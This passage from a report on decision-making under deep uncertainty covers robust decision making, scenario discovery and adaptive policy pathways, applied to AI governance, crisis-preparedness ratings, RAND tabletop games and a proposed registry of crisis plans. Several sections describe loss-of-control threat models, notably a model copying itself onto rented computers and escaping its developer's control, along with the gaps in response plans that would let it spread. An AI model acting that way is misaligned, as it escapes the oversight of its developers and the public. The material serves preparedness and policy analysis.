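| C | 8 (2) | 7 (0) | 3 (1) | 3 | 2 | 7.3 |

Very cautious officials might choose the policy whose lowest score is highest. If *u*(*a*, *s*) is the score of policy *a* in scenario *s*, they want the policy that achieves maxₐ minₛ *u*(*a*, *s*). The lowest scores are 1, 4 and 3, so they choose B. This rule, the best worst case, requires no probabilities, and officials need only say which of two outcomes is worse, not by how much. But the rule ignores most of the table. Officials would still choose B if A scored 1,000 under slow progress, or if take-off were extremely unlikely.

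Officials who worry about looking foolish afterwards might instead choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The regret of policy *a* in scenario *s* is *r*(*a*, *s*) = *b*(*s*) − *u*(*a*, *s*), where *b*(*s*) is the best available score in that scenario. The largest regrets are 3 for A, 6 for B and 2 for C, so they choose C. B's largest regret occurs under slow progress, where it scores 6 points less than A. This rule needs no probabilities either, but it requires subtracting scores, so a point must represent the same amount of good or harm in every scenario.

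A proposal that nobody wants can also change the result. Suppose someone suggests policy D, a crash programme that scores 1, 1 and 10. D's largest regret is 9, so officials reject it. But D raises the best score in take-off from 4 to 10, which increases C's largest regret to 7. B now wins because its largest regret is only 6. The rule comes from the statistician L. J. Savage, who recognised several other faults in it. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) note two that matter in group decisions in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of long-term planning. A view counts equally however few people hold it, and members can steer the result by lying about the weight they give to different futures.

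A ministry may have a standard it must meet, such as keeping hospitals open during a cyberattack, and gain little from exceeding it. It can then count the scenarios in which each policy reaches a minimum score *m*, and choose the policy with the highest count. The economist Herbert Simon called settling for a good enough option "satisficing". The policy chosen depends on *m*. With a standard of 4, B passes in all three scenarios, while A and C pass in two. With a standard of 7, C passes in two, A in one and B in none. With a standard of 9, only A passes in any scenario.

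Counting also treats a narrow miss the same as a disaster, and it gives extra influence to whatever kind of scenario planners have written most often. That influence can be large. In one US emergency-planning set, 12 of the 15 scenarios concerned terrorism, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study that applies several decision rules to one table of ratings.

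Officials who are willing to state probabilities can calculate each policy's expected value, *E*(*a*) = Σₛ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*). Suppose they give slow progress a probability of 0.7, steady progress 0.2 and take-off 0.1. Policy A then gets 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.3, compared with 4.0 for B and 7.3 for C, so they choose A. This is predict-then-act applied to a table of scores. It uses every score, but it depends on the probabilities and assumes that a large enough gain in one future makes up for a disaster in another. If a score of 1 means permanently losing control of AI, many people would reject that assumption.

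The same nine scores can therefore justify any of the three policies. Policy C comes first or second under every rule, which is a reasonable argument for it if ministers can't agree on how cautious to be.

### Robust Decision Making

Officials can score three policies in three scenarios by hand. Robust Decision Making (RDM) uses a computer to test policies against hundreds to millions of futures. The aim is to find a policy that performs reasonably well across many of those futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

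Analysts first frame the decision under four headings, abbreviated XLRM. X stands for uncertainties outside the government's control, L for the policy levers it can use, R for the relationships between actions and outcomes, and M for the measures people will use to judge the results. Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on sustainable development in the twenty-first century. Their uncertainties included how fast the world economy would grow and how fast pollution per unit of output would fall, which they called decoupling. The levers were policies to speed up decoupling. RAND experts stood in for people on different sides of the debate. Of the four measures of success, some covered the whole world and others only rich countries, with and without extra weight for the environment.

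The analysts then run a model for many combinations of policy and future. The RAND team used a simple simulation called Wonderland and did not treat its results as forecasts. They wanted a wide variety of plausible futures. They preferred including a few impossible ones to leaving out one that mattered, because they could later examine and discard a suspicious future but could not examine one they had never included.

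For each run, they calculated the policy's regret under each measure *m*, so the earlier formula became *r*ₘ(*a*, *f*) = *b*ₘ(*f*) − *u*ₘ(*a*, *f*), where *f* is the future. They also calculated relative regret, which divides regret by the best available result, because falling $100 short of the best policy matters more when that policy would have earned $200 than when it would have earned $1 million. Lempert and his co-authors count a policy as robust if its regret is small across many futures and many measures, so a policy that works only by the standards of people who care about economic growth would not qualify.

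After finding a promising policy, the analysts look for futures in which it fails. One early candidate, Slight Speed-Up, increased the rate of decoupling by a fixed amount. The analysts tried it in three futures modelled on scenarios by the Global Scenario Group, a team of sustainability researchers. Its regret never exceeded 0.1% on any of the four measures, and it averted the collapse in the grimmest of the three. A planner with only those scenarios would probably have adopted it. But when the analysts searched a much wider range of futures, the policy failed in many of them by the standards of people who cared about the environment or poorer countries. No other fixed increase did well enough everywhere.

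The researchers therefore replaced the policy's fixed increase with milestones, so that governments could adjust their efforts as results came in. A more aggressive search found futures in which the milestone policies failed too. The team added another layer of adaptation and called the result Safety Valve. It did well in nearly every future, although further searching found some exceptions.

The researchers used probabilities only at this stage. They varied the probability of the remaining bad futures, rather than estimating it, to find out how likely someone would have to think those futures were before preferring a different policy.

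The same method works on the invented table. If the probability of steady progress stays at 0.2 and the rest is split between slow progress and take-off, A has the highest expected value until take-off reaches a probability of 0.35, C has the highest from there to 0.76, and B above that. Two ministers who put take-off at 5% and 30% would both choose A, so they don't need to settle their disagreement. Ministers at 30% and 40% do, even though their estimates are much closer, because one would choose A and the other C.

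Lempert (2020) calls RDM a "backwards" analysis because analysts start with a policy and then look for the futures in which it fails. They then have to decide how much to protect against those futures. *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* describes this as evaluating the trade-offs in hedging against a policy's vulnerabilities. In the invented example, moving from A to C loses 2 points under slow progress but gains 1 under steady progress and 2 in take-off.

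### Finding scenarios among the failures

A search through a million futures might find 50,000 in which a policy fails, which is too many for a minister to read about individually. Scenario discovery summarises them. Groves and Lempert (2007), in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*, applied it to water management in California. They ran simulation models many times and used statistics to identify the cases that mattered most to decision-makers' choice. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, define the resulting scenarios as sets of future states in which a proposed policy fails to meet its goals.

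Scenario discovery reverses the order that the Government Office for Science followed. It starts with the policy, so a different policy will usually lead to different scenarios.

One common algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with all the futures and trims a thin slice from the top or bottom of one variable's range. It chooses the slice that leaves the highest proportion of failures among the remaining futures, then repeats. The result is a box, a set of limits on a few variables that an analyst can describe in a sentence. Analysts assess a box by its coverage (the share of all failures that fall inside it) and its density (the share of futures inside it that are failures).

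Suppose analysts test a licensing system for AI developers in 1,000 futures and it fails in 200. The algorithm finds a box in which the cost of training a dangerous model falls more than tenfold within five years and at least one major chip-producing country stays outside the system. The box contains 180 futures, and the system fails in 150 of them. Its coverage is 150/200, or 75%, and its density is 150/180, or about 83%. A minister could respond, for example, by delaying the system until the chip producers have joined.

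The other 50 failures lie outside the box. Trimming the box further usually raises density but lowers coverage, so someone has to decide when the description is good enough. A neat box could also draw attention away from scattered failures, which may be rarer but much worse.

In RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study*, researchers worked with the district's staff and outside water managers to reduce the many futures they had modelled to three simple scenarios, each describing conditions that would require major changes in management or investment. The researchers then proposed a way to monitor conditions, so that the district would have some warning of which problems in its plan it needed to address.

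### Policies with a sell-by date

Monitoring is the basis of dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method for planning a sequence of policies instead of a single permanent one. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues developed it in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013) for decisions such as how to protect the Netherlands from floods and drought over the next century. They observe that a fixed plan is likely to fail if the future differs from the ones its planners considered, and that governments usually change course anyway, without having prepared to.

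Planners define success in terms they can check, then estimate when each possible policy would stop meeting that definition. Haasnoot and her colleagues call the conditions under which this happens an adaptation tipping point, and the time when those conditions arrive the policy's sell-by date. The date varies between scenarios, so planners give a range, such as 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest. Before that date, the government has to move to another policy. Planners draw the possible sequences of policies on a map that resembles a metro map, with stations where one policy ends and the government can change to another.

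The map shows planners how choosing one policy now affects the choices available later. In a simplified Dutch case, success meant no floods, enough fresh water in at least nine years out of ten, and no damage to nature, all for 100 years. The scenarios included a sea-level rise of 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100 and a population that fell from 16 million to 12 million or grew to 24 million. The researchers estimated that the existing policy would work for about 30 years and that modest improvements would add about ten more.

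The government could then protect the land around the IJsselmeer, a large lake, in two ways. It could let the lake rise with the sea and build up the dikes, so that excess water would still drain out by gravity. Or it could hold the lake at its present level and install very large pumps. A higher lake would also store more water for droughts. The government would lose that option if it chose the pumps, but someone comparing only flood policies would miss this.

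Planners finish by adding signposts and triggers to the preferred sequence. A signpost is something they agree to keep measuring, and a trigger is the value at which a prepared response begins. The response might be to correct the plan, defend it, take advantage of good news, or fully reassess the plan if its main assumptions no longer hold. The trigger has to come well before the tipping point. If new dikes take 15 years to build and confirming a trend takes five years of measurements, the warning has to start at least 20 years before the old dikes become inadequate.

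AI companies already use something similar. For example, the signpost might be a new model's score on a test of whether it can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. The trigger would be a score the company fixed in advance, and the response would be to withhold the model until stronger safeguards are ready. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes arrangements of this kind at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He credits them with clear triggers and firm commitments, but objects that each company looks mainly at its own models and deals with one type of hazard at a time. He argues that none of the policies has an explicit trigger for a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself. It would be unclear how dangerous such a model was, or who should act.

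Setting a trigger is hard because errors in either direction do harm. Mengesha notes that false alarms damage the system's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed signals let harm build up undetected. If a false alarm causes a loss of *F* and a missed danger causes a loss of *M*, a government should act once the probability of real danger exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). When the loss from missing the danger is 20 times as large, that probability is 1/21, or a little under 5%. Triggers also depend on a signpost that moves visibly, and it may not when harm builds up slowly. Someone also has to keep paying for the measurements, perhaps for years in which nothing happens.

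### Does this avoid prediction?

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013), a short guide to robust decision making (RDM), argues that policymakers facing deep uncertainty need more than analysis based on prediction. The title is somewhat overstated, because analysts who use RDM can avoid choosing a single most likely future but still make judgements about likelihood throughout the process.

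They do so first when they decide which futures are plausible. In the 2003 study's example, analysts can limit the range because they know that economic growth is unlikely to average more than 4% a year over the whole century. That is a forecast, though a cautious one. Haasnoot and her co-authors worked out their sell-by dates by assuming that climate and society would change at a constant rate. If sea levels rose slowly at first and quickly later, the dates would be different.

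The way analysts sample futures can also introduce probabilities. Suppose they think that some measure of AI capability will double every 4 to 12 months but have no idea where in that range the answer lies, and they are testing a policy that fails whenever capability doubles in less than eight months. If they spread their futures evenly over doubling times, the policy fails in 50% of them. If they spread them evenly over the number of doublings in a year, from one to three, it fails in 75%, although they claimed the same ignorance in both cases. Anyone who reports the percentage of futures in which a policy succeeds has in effect assigned probabilities to those futures.

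Choosing the scores and standards also takes judgement. Raising the minimum standard from 4 to 7 in the invented table changed the winner from B to C, and a government cannot compute which standard to use. Preferring robust policies is not neutral either. Lempert and his co-authors acknowledge that someone unhappy with the present situation, such as an entrepreneur who cares mostly about the few futures with enormous gains, might sensibly prefer a gamble. A country that felt it was losing the AI race might reason the same way.

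Defenders of RDM have a good answer to part of this. The search for failures does not depend on how many futures of each kind are in the set. A single plausible future in which a policy ends in disaster is worth knowing about, and the analyst can find it without estimating its probability. RDM also leaves probability until late in the analysis, when people may need to settle only one or two figures. Lempert and his colleagues say that anyone who adopts a policy should know which futures and values they are treating as unimportant, but do not claim that the method removes judgement.

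Testing a policy against many futures works only if the set contains something close to what actually happens, and analysts can't check that beforehand. The UK's influenza planners could have tested their policy against a million influenza pandemics and still found no need for mass testing.

### Are a few scenarios enough for AI policy?

Some people who work on AI governance think the subject is too complicated for a handful of scenarios. In a crisis over Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made, China might block exports of chips, block imports of the materials for making them, or invade. The factories might keep running, stand idle, be captured intact, or burn. The US might or might not have built its own factories, stockpiled chips, and offered residence to Taiwanese engineers. The Dutch government, which can restrict exports of the machines used to make advanced chips,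 might or might not cooperate. That gives 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 192 combinations, without counting differences in how capable AI is at the time. Five scenarios can cover only a few of them.

People also find it hard to follow so many interactions in their heads. Lempert and his co-authors cite research by the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that people mentally rehearsing a plan usually handle no more than three variables and six steps. Exploratory modelling is meant to help with this. Analysts run many computer experiments to learn what would follow from different assumptions, rather than building one model to stand in for the real world. Mengesha recommends RDM for AI policy on these grounds, proposing that governments and companies test their plans against hundreds of plausible futures. The Slight Speed-Up case supports his proposal, since a policy that looked almost perfect in three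 scenarios failed once the computer searched more widely.

However, exploratory modelling requires analysts to write down the relationships under the R in XLRM, and experts on AI disagree about many of them. Water engineers know fairly well how a 10% drop in rainfall affects a reservoir, but nobody has an equation of similar quality for how a rival company will respond to a licensing law, or for how much a month's delay improves safety. Analysts can try several versions of a relationship, but Lempert and his colleagues found this harder to automate than varying the numbers. They also couldn't test whether spending on education or scientific research would help, because Wonderland included neither. Adding detail to a model can let it cover more policies, but they compare adding detail in the hope of better predictions to a dog chasing its tail.

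If several think tanks adopted the same model, they would share its mistakes. Organisations that plan separately are likely to overlook different things, so one may be ready for an event that surprises the others. A common model would save money but remove some of that protection.

Language models may make this kind of work faster. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT to turn people's plain descriptions of a problem into simulation code, in four stages with human checks at each. They tried it on a polluted lake problem, which is a standard test case with published code, and on a wind-power company bidding in an electricity market. They got acceptable models after a few rounds of correction. Both problems were small and hypothetical, though, and they present the method as a way to produce a first draft. It could save a ministry weeks of programming and help it include the views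 of people who can't code, but the language model has no special knowledge of how governments and AI companies would behave.

A ministry could reasonably start by modelling the parts of AI policy where the relationships are better understood, such as electricity demand from data centres or how long the country could manage without new chips. For questions such as whether a treaty would hold, a computer could still list combinations that officials had overlooked, but the officials would have to work out what would happen in each.

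## What have AI scenario exercises found?

People who work through AI scenarios have so far learned more about gaps in government preparations than about the future of AI. In one recent exercise, a small research team rated what a government would need in each of 28 AI crises. In another, RAND asked people from government, business and civil society to play out an economic crisis. Both teams concluded that governments lack capabilities they would need. There is much less published evidence that anyone has changed a policy as a result.

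### Rating what a government would need

In a pilot released in August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues looked for capabilities that would be useful across many kinds of AI crisis. They defined a capability as an action a government can take on a particular target, such as cutting off an AI system already in public use. Officials can work through a scenario without estimating how likely it is. For example, they can ask who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers, which agency would take charge, and what law would let that agency order a shutdown. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment does require likelihood estimates, and it leaves out emerging risks that lie more than two years ahead or that assessors consider less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year.

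The researchers chose four classes of threat and gave each class three axes with two values.

| Threat class | Axis | Axis | Axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Few or many actors have the AI | Harm is tangible or intangible | AI has or hasn't begun improving itself |
| Power concentration | Someone intends the outcome, or nobody does | The actor has or lacks authority to use AI this way | AI acts alone, or a person approves the action |
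| AI and biology | Someone intends the outcome, or nobody does | The actor has or lacks authority to use AI this way | Few or many actors have the AI |
| AI and cyberattacks | Someone intends the outcome, or nobody does | Few or many actors have the AI | AI acts alone, or a person approves the action |

The combinations give 2³ = 8 scenarios per class, or 32 in total, although the team's full matrix has 28 and one of its charts has 29. If several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team kept the most severe one. It also preferred crises with a clear trigger event, so the library leans towards sudden and severe crises.

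The team drew up a list of 65 capabilities from earlier research on AI governance and emergency response. With 28 scenarios, that makes 1,820 pairs, and raters had up to five questions to answer about each:

- Would the capability meet a need that the crisis creates? (yes or no)
- Could a competent government improvise it in time? (yes or no)
- Would the response fail without it? (yes or no)
- How much would it change the outcome? (from 1, negligible, to 3, major)
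- How much harm would using it do? (from 1, money and effort only, to 3, harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the risk)

The answers depend on when the government acts. Disconnecting a rogue model may work best an hour after it escapes, but nobody may have noticed by then. The team therefore divided each scenario into moments and chose the first one when three conditions held: the need had arisen, a government acting in good faith would know it should act and agree to do so, and the action could still reach its target. Raters judged the capability's effect at that moment.

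Assuming that the government acts in good faith makes sense in scenarios about a pandemic or a cyberattack. It is a problem in scenarios about concentrated power, because if ministers are seizing power, a better-equipped government could be more dangerous.

### Five rules, mostly one ranking

The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities. It then applied five decision rules to the ratings. Under each rule, a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it meets the rule's conditions.

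| Rule | When a capability counts |
|---|---|
| No regret | It meets a need, changes the outcome at least partly and does no severe harm |
| Decisive only | It changes the outcome in a major way and does no severe harm |
| Do no harm | It changes the outcome at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It changes the outcome at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst case | It meets the load-bearing conditions in an existential scenario |

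Two coordination capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under nearly every rule. If this result holds up, a government could start work on them before deciding how cautious to be. Mengesha and his co-authors suggest two inexpensive steps for governments: naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and checking which working relationships officials already have with AI companies and allied regulators. They cite research by Chatham House, a British think tank, which found that governments formed such networks during, rather than before, the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19.

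The ranking is very tentative. Members of the research team rated the items themselves, at most twice each, and say they hold the result lightly. The five rules also agree partly because they overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated rules would be. Any capability that passes "decisive only" or "do no harm" in a scenario automatically passes "no regret" there, and "worst case" is the "load-bearing" rule applied to just seven scenarios.

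The ranking under "decisive only" was different. Mobilising institutions passed in one of the 28 scenarios (4%), while cutting off deployed AI systems passed in nine (32%), the highest share. Good coordination seems to help in most AI crises but almost never changes the course of one by itself. A government that prepared only the capabilities at the top of the no-regret ranking might be well organised and still have no way to stop the system causing the harm.

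Responding to some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If each had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, all 12 would work only 28% of the time (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). Making one of them completely reliable would raise this to just 31%. A government that closed the gaps one by one might therefore see little benefit until it had nearly finished. Biological scenarios required far fewer capabilities. These counts depend heavily on how strictly the raters judged whether a response would fail without a given capability. There were only one or two raters, and they could have produced the same pattern by calling capabilities essential too readily.

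The team also found that governments would struggle to improvise. The shortfall between the capabilities that would be useful and those a government could put together in time was 62% in loss-of-control scenarios, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks. Governments can adapt the institutions they already have for disease outbreaks and hacking, but they have much less to adapt for an AI system that nobody controls.

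Preparing for the worst case seemed to add only four capabilities to the list, namely cutting off computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. A list this short would be useful to a ministry with a small budget, but it is probably too simple. Cutting off deployed systems was decisive in about nine scenarios, and only seven counted as existential, so this capability may also matter outside the worst case. However, the team had not yet scored the severity of the cyber scenarios.

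In one scenario, called Winning the AGI Race, none of the 13 items on the researchers' list was indispensable. The researchers thought that either the list had a gap or an emergency response could not solve the problem.

### RAND's games about an economic crisis

RAND uses a series of games called Infinite Potential to study what people would do in a crisis when they disagree or have incomplete information, which is hard to learn from ratings. In the national security versions, players form a mock Principals Committee, the group of senior officials who advise the US president on security. A facilitator acting as the national security adviser presents a crisis, and the players work out what it means and recommend a response. In October 2025, Rich Girven of RAND described the aim as "not prediction but preparedness" and wrote that the team had run 52 of these two-hour sessions, using nine scenarios.

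*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) explains that each scenario is meant to be both an acute crisis and a signpost on the way to a world transformed by AI. In the Two Moonshots scenario, China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. An American company then says it already has AGI and asks Washington for immediate support. The number of runs varies a great deal between scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) draws on four runs. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws on ten runs, with 119 participants, of a scenario in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus starts a pandemic.

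RAND's largest published set of games concerns the economy. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma et al., 2026) draws together 26 games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026 with players from government, business and civil society. Some games used a scenario called Economic Crisis. The others used Business and Civil Society, in which players act as leaders of companies and civic organisations, according to Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026), a summary on a public discussion site.

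In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could put whole categories of workers out of work very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets. They also wanted capabilities and playbooks ready in case institutions lost legitimacy, the economy became unstable and people lost technical control of AI. Sytsma and colleagues conclude that the disruption could outpace every tool the US government currently has.

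This is useful evidence about what well-informed people think is missing. It is much weaker evidence about how fast jobs would disappear, because the designers built a severe economic shock into the game and the players reasoned from there. Suppose a benefits system can process 20,000 new claims a week. If 25,000 people a week lose their jobs, the backlog grows by 5,000 a week, which managers can probably handle by hiring temporary staff. If 100,000 do, it grows by 80,000 a week and the system soon fails. Players might give the same warning in both cases, but the government would need to respond very differently.

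Running the game 26 times makes it less likely that a warning came from one unusual group. It does not test the scenario itself, since every group received much the same premise. RAND could learn more by varying the starting conditions. For example, half the groups could begin with a generous income-support scheme already in place. If those groups still reported that the safety net had failed, that would suggest that a lack of money was not the only problem.

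Games are better at exposing practical gaps. Two officials may discover that each expected the other to be in charge, or a minister may ask for a legal power that doesn't exist. These findings don't depend on the probability of the crisis, and officials can check them afterwards by reading the law or ringing the other department.

Facilitators of another game, Intelligence Rising, have drawn broader lessons from 43 sessions over four years. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report that AI races destabilised the simulated world, that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe, and that companies' interests were hard to reconcile with their governments'. Players discovered these problems by causing them, which may teach more than a briefing could. But a game's rules partly determine its lessons. If the rules make hurried development more dangerous, players will learn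 that racing is dangerous even if the designers misjudged how dangerous it is.

### After the safety net fails

In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Google DeepMind researchers assessed 24 labour, welfare and tax policies under levels of disruption ranging from mild job-market friction to a theoretical economy without human labour. They recommend a "least regret" strategy centred on a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy.

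Under a negative income tax, anyone whose income is below a threshold receives a share of the difference from the state. With a threshold of £20,000 and a rate of 50%, someone with no income would get £10,000 a year and someone earning £12,000 would get £4,000. Payments rise automatically when wages fall, so the government doesn't have to forecast how many jobs AI will replace or decide whose job loss was due to AI. But the cost rises with the number of people who lose their income. Supporting 2 million people with no income would cost £20 billion a year, and supporting 10 million would cost £100 billion, while the government would be collecting less tax on wages. A policy can therefore help the right people in every scenario and still be unaffordable in the worst one. The DeepMind team also used an automated, multi-agent system to evaluate the policies, so people who have run tax and welfare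 systems need to check its ranking.

In RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) argue that businesses and civil society could partly make up for government inaction, since private companies do most of the leading AI research and move faster than regulators. They based this on a literature review, interviews and five tabletop exercises. Companies and charities could help by acting sooner than the state, but they can't levy taxes or compel a competitor to stop.

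### Have governments changed policy because of AI scenarios?

The UK's Government Office for Science says that government departments have used its first set of AI scenarios to stress-test policies, and that the scenarios are in regular demand. Neither its introduction to the 2026 edition nor Aldane's coverage of the launch names a department that used them or a policy that changed. Departments may well have internal examples, but the published evidence is too thin to show whether the scenarios altered decisions or mainly gave officials something interesting to discuss.

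A convincing case would describe the policy before the exercise, the scenario in which it failed, and what officials then changed. Departments would produce such a record if they followed the office's advice, which Aldane summarises, and published the results. The office asks them to consider how they would meet their objectives in each scenario, what they would measure to know which future was approaching, and where their plan would fail. It also asks them to consider which scenario is best for the UK, whether people in other countries would prefer a different one, and whether their own proposal makes some futures more likely.

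For example, a department might plan to retrain 50,000 office workers. The scheme may be too large for Slow Burn, where most job losses are in a few fields such as customer service and accountancy. In Transformation Economy, where only half of displaced workers find new jobs, many trainees will qualify for jobs that don't exist. The department could therefore track how many trainees find work within six months and make it easy to move money from training to income support.

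The office also recommends backcasting, in which a team picks a desirable future and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. This gives officials a list of things to do, whereas a stress test mostly identifies what might go wrong. For example, a team that chose Augmented Growth would need allied countries to have agreed on AI safety standards by 2030. Compliance is still hard to confirm in that scenario, so the team might decide that Britain should start funding verification research now.

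Mengesha and colleagues, working outside government, compared their scenarios with the UK government's five worlds and judged that every crisis could occur in at least two of them. They conclude that ministers can't dismiss the crises as outside the government's own view of the future. That is fair, but most of the crises fitted the Take-Off world much better than the Slow Burn world, so a minister who expected slow progress could reasonably give them less priority. The team also objects that the UK scenarios don't work out what the government must be able to do in each world.

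Canada's government has also taken part in a scenario exercise. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, records a full-day exercise that CIGI held with the Privy Council Office in spring 2025. The office supports the prime minister and cabinet, so the exercise reached officials who work close to the top of government. But taking part in an exercise doesn't mean that officials will change policy because of it, as Britain's coronavirus rehearsal in 2016 showed.

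### How the UK scenarios look by the end of 2026

Departments that use the scenarios also have to keep up with events. The Government Office for Science's new edition, published in June 2026, cited figures from METR, an independent group that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of software task that a leading model can finish about half the time, based on how long the task would take a person. That length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months.

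In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. If METR's measure of task length also grew twice as fast, it would double about every six weeks.

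This makes Slow Burn look less likely but doesn't rule it out. Progress in that scenario slows after 2028, so a very fast 2026 is compatible with it. AI also speeds up AI research in the scenario, without fully automating it. But in 2030 its AI systems still struggle with open-ended tasks and new ideas, and the more AI improves before 2028, the harder it is to believe that a slowdown would leave it at that level. Officials could keep the slowdown but have it happen at a higher level of ability.

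Such evidence should change how likely people think each scenario is. Suppose an official thought Slow Burn four times as likely as Take-Off, then judged that the acceleration was three times as likely to occur on the way to Take-Off as on the way to Slow Burn. The odds would shift from 4 to 1 to 4 to 3. A policy that worked only under slow progress would now be a poor choice, though the official should still want to know how other policies perform under slow progress. METR looked at one company and at tasks with clear goals, so an official might reasonably shift the odds less.

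Other events are harder to interpret. The escapes of AI agents that Régis and her co-authors mentioned fit both Open Frontier and Take-Off. They are also possible in Slow Burn, where AI systems still behave unexpectedly but do limited damage. It matters more whether the set includes the combination of events that actually occurs. For instance, very rapid progress alongside strong international cooperation would match none of the five worlds, and departments would need to write a sixth.

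A scenario can become less useful in this way without discrediting the method, since planners use several because they expect some to turn out wrong. It would be stronger evidence against the method if important events repeatedly fell outside the whole set. Even this is hard to judge in the UK case, because the office allows for mixtures of its scenarios, and almost any future could count as a mixture. Departments could make the test fairer by writing down in advance what would lead them to drop or rewrite a scenario.

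They would also have to revise the set often. The office replaced its first scenarios 14 months after publishing them. The US went much longer without revising its National Planning Scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues note that a set from the mid-2000s kept shaping the country's list of emergency capabilities long after the threats had changed.

### A registry of crisis plans

Good scenarios may do little to prepare a country if every organisation keeps its planned response to itself. In his paper on frontier AI safety policies, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to make those responses visible before a crisis. An independent panel with rotating members would choose a library of scenarios, and a public authority would maintain it. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file if-then plans stating what would make them act, what they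 would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would look for gaps and duplication, and update the library after drills and real incidents.

If a model copies itself onto rented computers, its developer might plan to alert the cloud provider within an hour. The provider might plan to wait for a government order before closing a customer's account, while the responsible agency expects to need two days to issue one. Each plan looks reasonable by itself, but together they give the model two days to copy itself elsewhere. A reviewer who had all three plans could spot this in an afternoon and ask the agency to prepare an emergency order.

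The registry would also address a gap in existing law. Mengesha and colleagues point out that rules on reporting serious AI incidents, such as California's SB-53, assume that someone in government can investigate and contain whatever a company reports, but don't specify how. Agencies would have to explain this in their filings, which may be the registry's most useful feature.

Companies have several reasons not to join. Mengesha observes that they benefit from staying vague, which preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors and lets managers change their minds. Preparing a serious plan also takes money and staff, and much of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a plan costs a company £10 million to prepare and is worth £1 million to each of 30 organisations, including the company itself. The plan is worth £30 million in total, but the company loses £9 million by preparing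 it. Governments and companies may also refuse to reveal weaknesses or capabilities that a rival could exploit. Mengesha would therefore restrict access to the plans, though the scenario library could be public.

He suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. The bond would have to be very large. If withdrawing a model would cost a company £500 million, and it thinks inaction carries a 50% chance of losing the bond, a bond below £1 billion leaves it better off doing nothing. Companies could also protect their bonds by filing triggers so extreme or vague that they would almost never apply. The authority would therefore have to judge each trigger, which is difficult when the company knows much more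 about its models.

Conditional promises could also lead to deadlock. Mengesha and colleagues report that the February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy made any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by its rivals. If every company filed a plan to slow down only after the others had, none would slow down first. A registry would at least expose the deadlock, and a government could break it by requiring all of them to act on the same date.

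Mengesha acknowledges other ways the registry could fail. The library might omit the crisis that actually occurs, or become too long for anyone to prepare for properly. Companies might lobby for a narrow set of scenarios, while agencies push for a wide one that expands their powers. Organisations might file impressive plans they have no ability or intention to carry out, and everyone else might feel safer than they should.

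He argues that an imperfect registry soon would be better than a perfect one later, and that one country, or two allies such as the US and the UK, could start without waiting for a global agreement. The registry would need only a set of scenarios, some willing organisations, a body to review the plans and regular exercises. The exercises are probably the most important part. A cloud provider that promises to close an account within an hour can prove it in an unannounced drill, and a regulator who runs the drill will learn more than by rereading the plan.

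## Does working through scenarios improve judgement?

Advocates of scenario planning claim that it leads people to consider a wider range of futures, makes their judgements less biased, and improves their organisations' performance. One of these claims can be true without the others. An official who pictures a collapse in AI investment for the first time is considering a wider range of futures, but may then overestimate how likely a collapse is.

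Researchers have measured the first two benefits in a handful of experiments, mostly with students, and have very little evidence on the third. *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis* (Frith and Tapinos, 2020) says that most of the literature claims the method works but rarely backs this with robust evidence. *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention* (Balarezo and Nielsen, 2017) finds too little evidence on outcomes, much of it from practitioners describing their own work.

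### Confidence and framing

People tend to be overconfident about their forecasts. When managers give ranges they are 90% sure will contain next year's market share, the true figure usually falls outside those ranges much more than 10% of the time. Scenarios might help by making managers picture a year in which their expectations turn out wrong.

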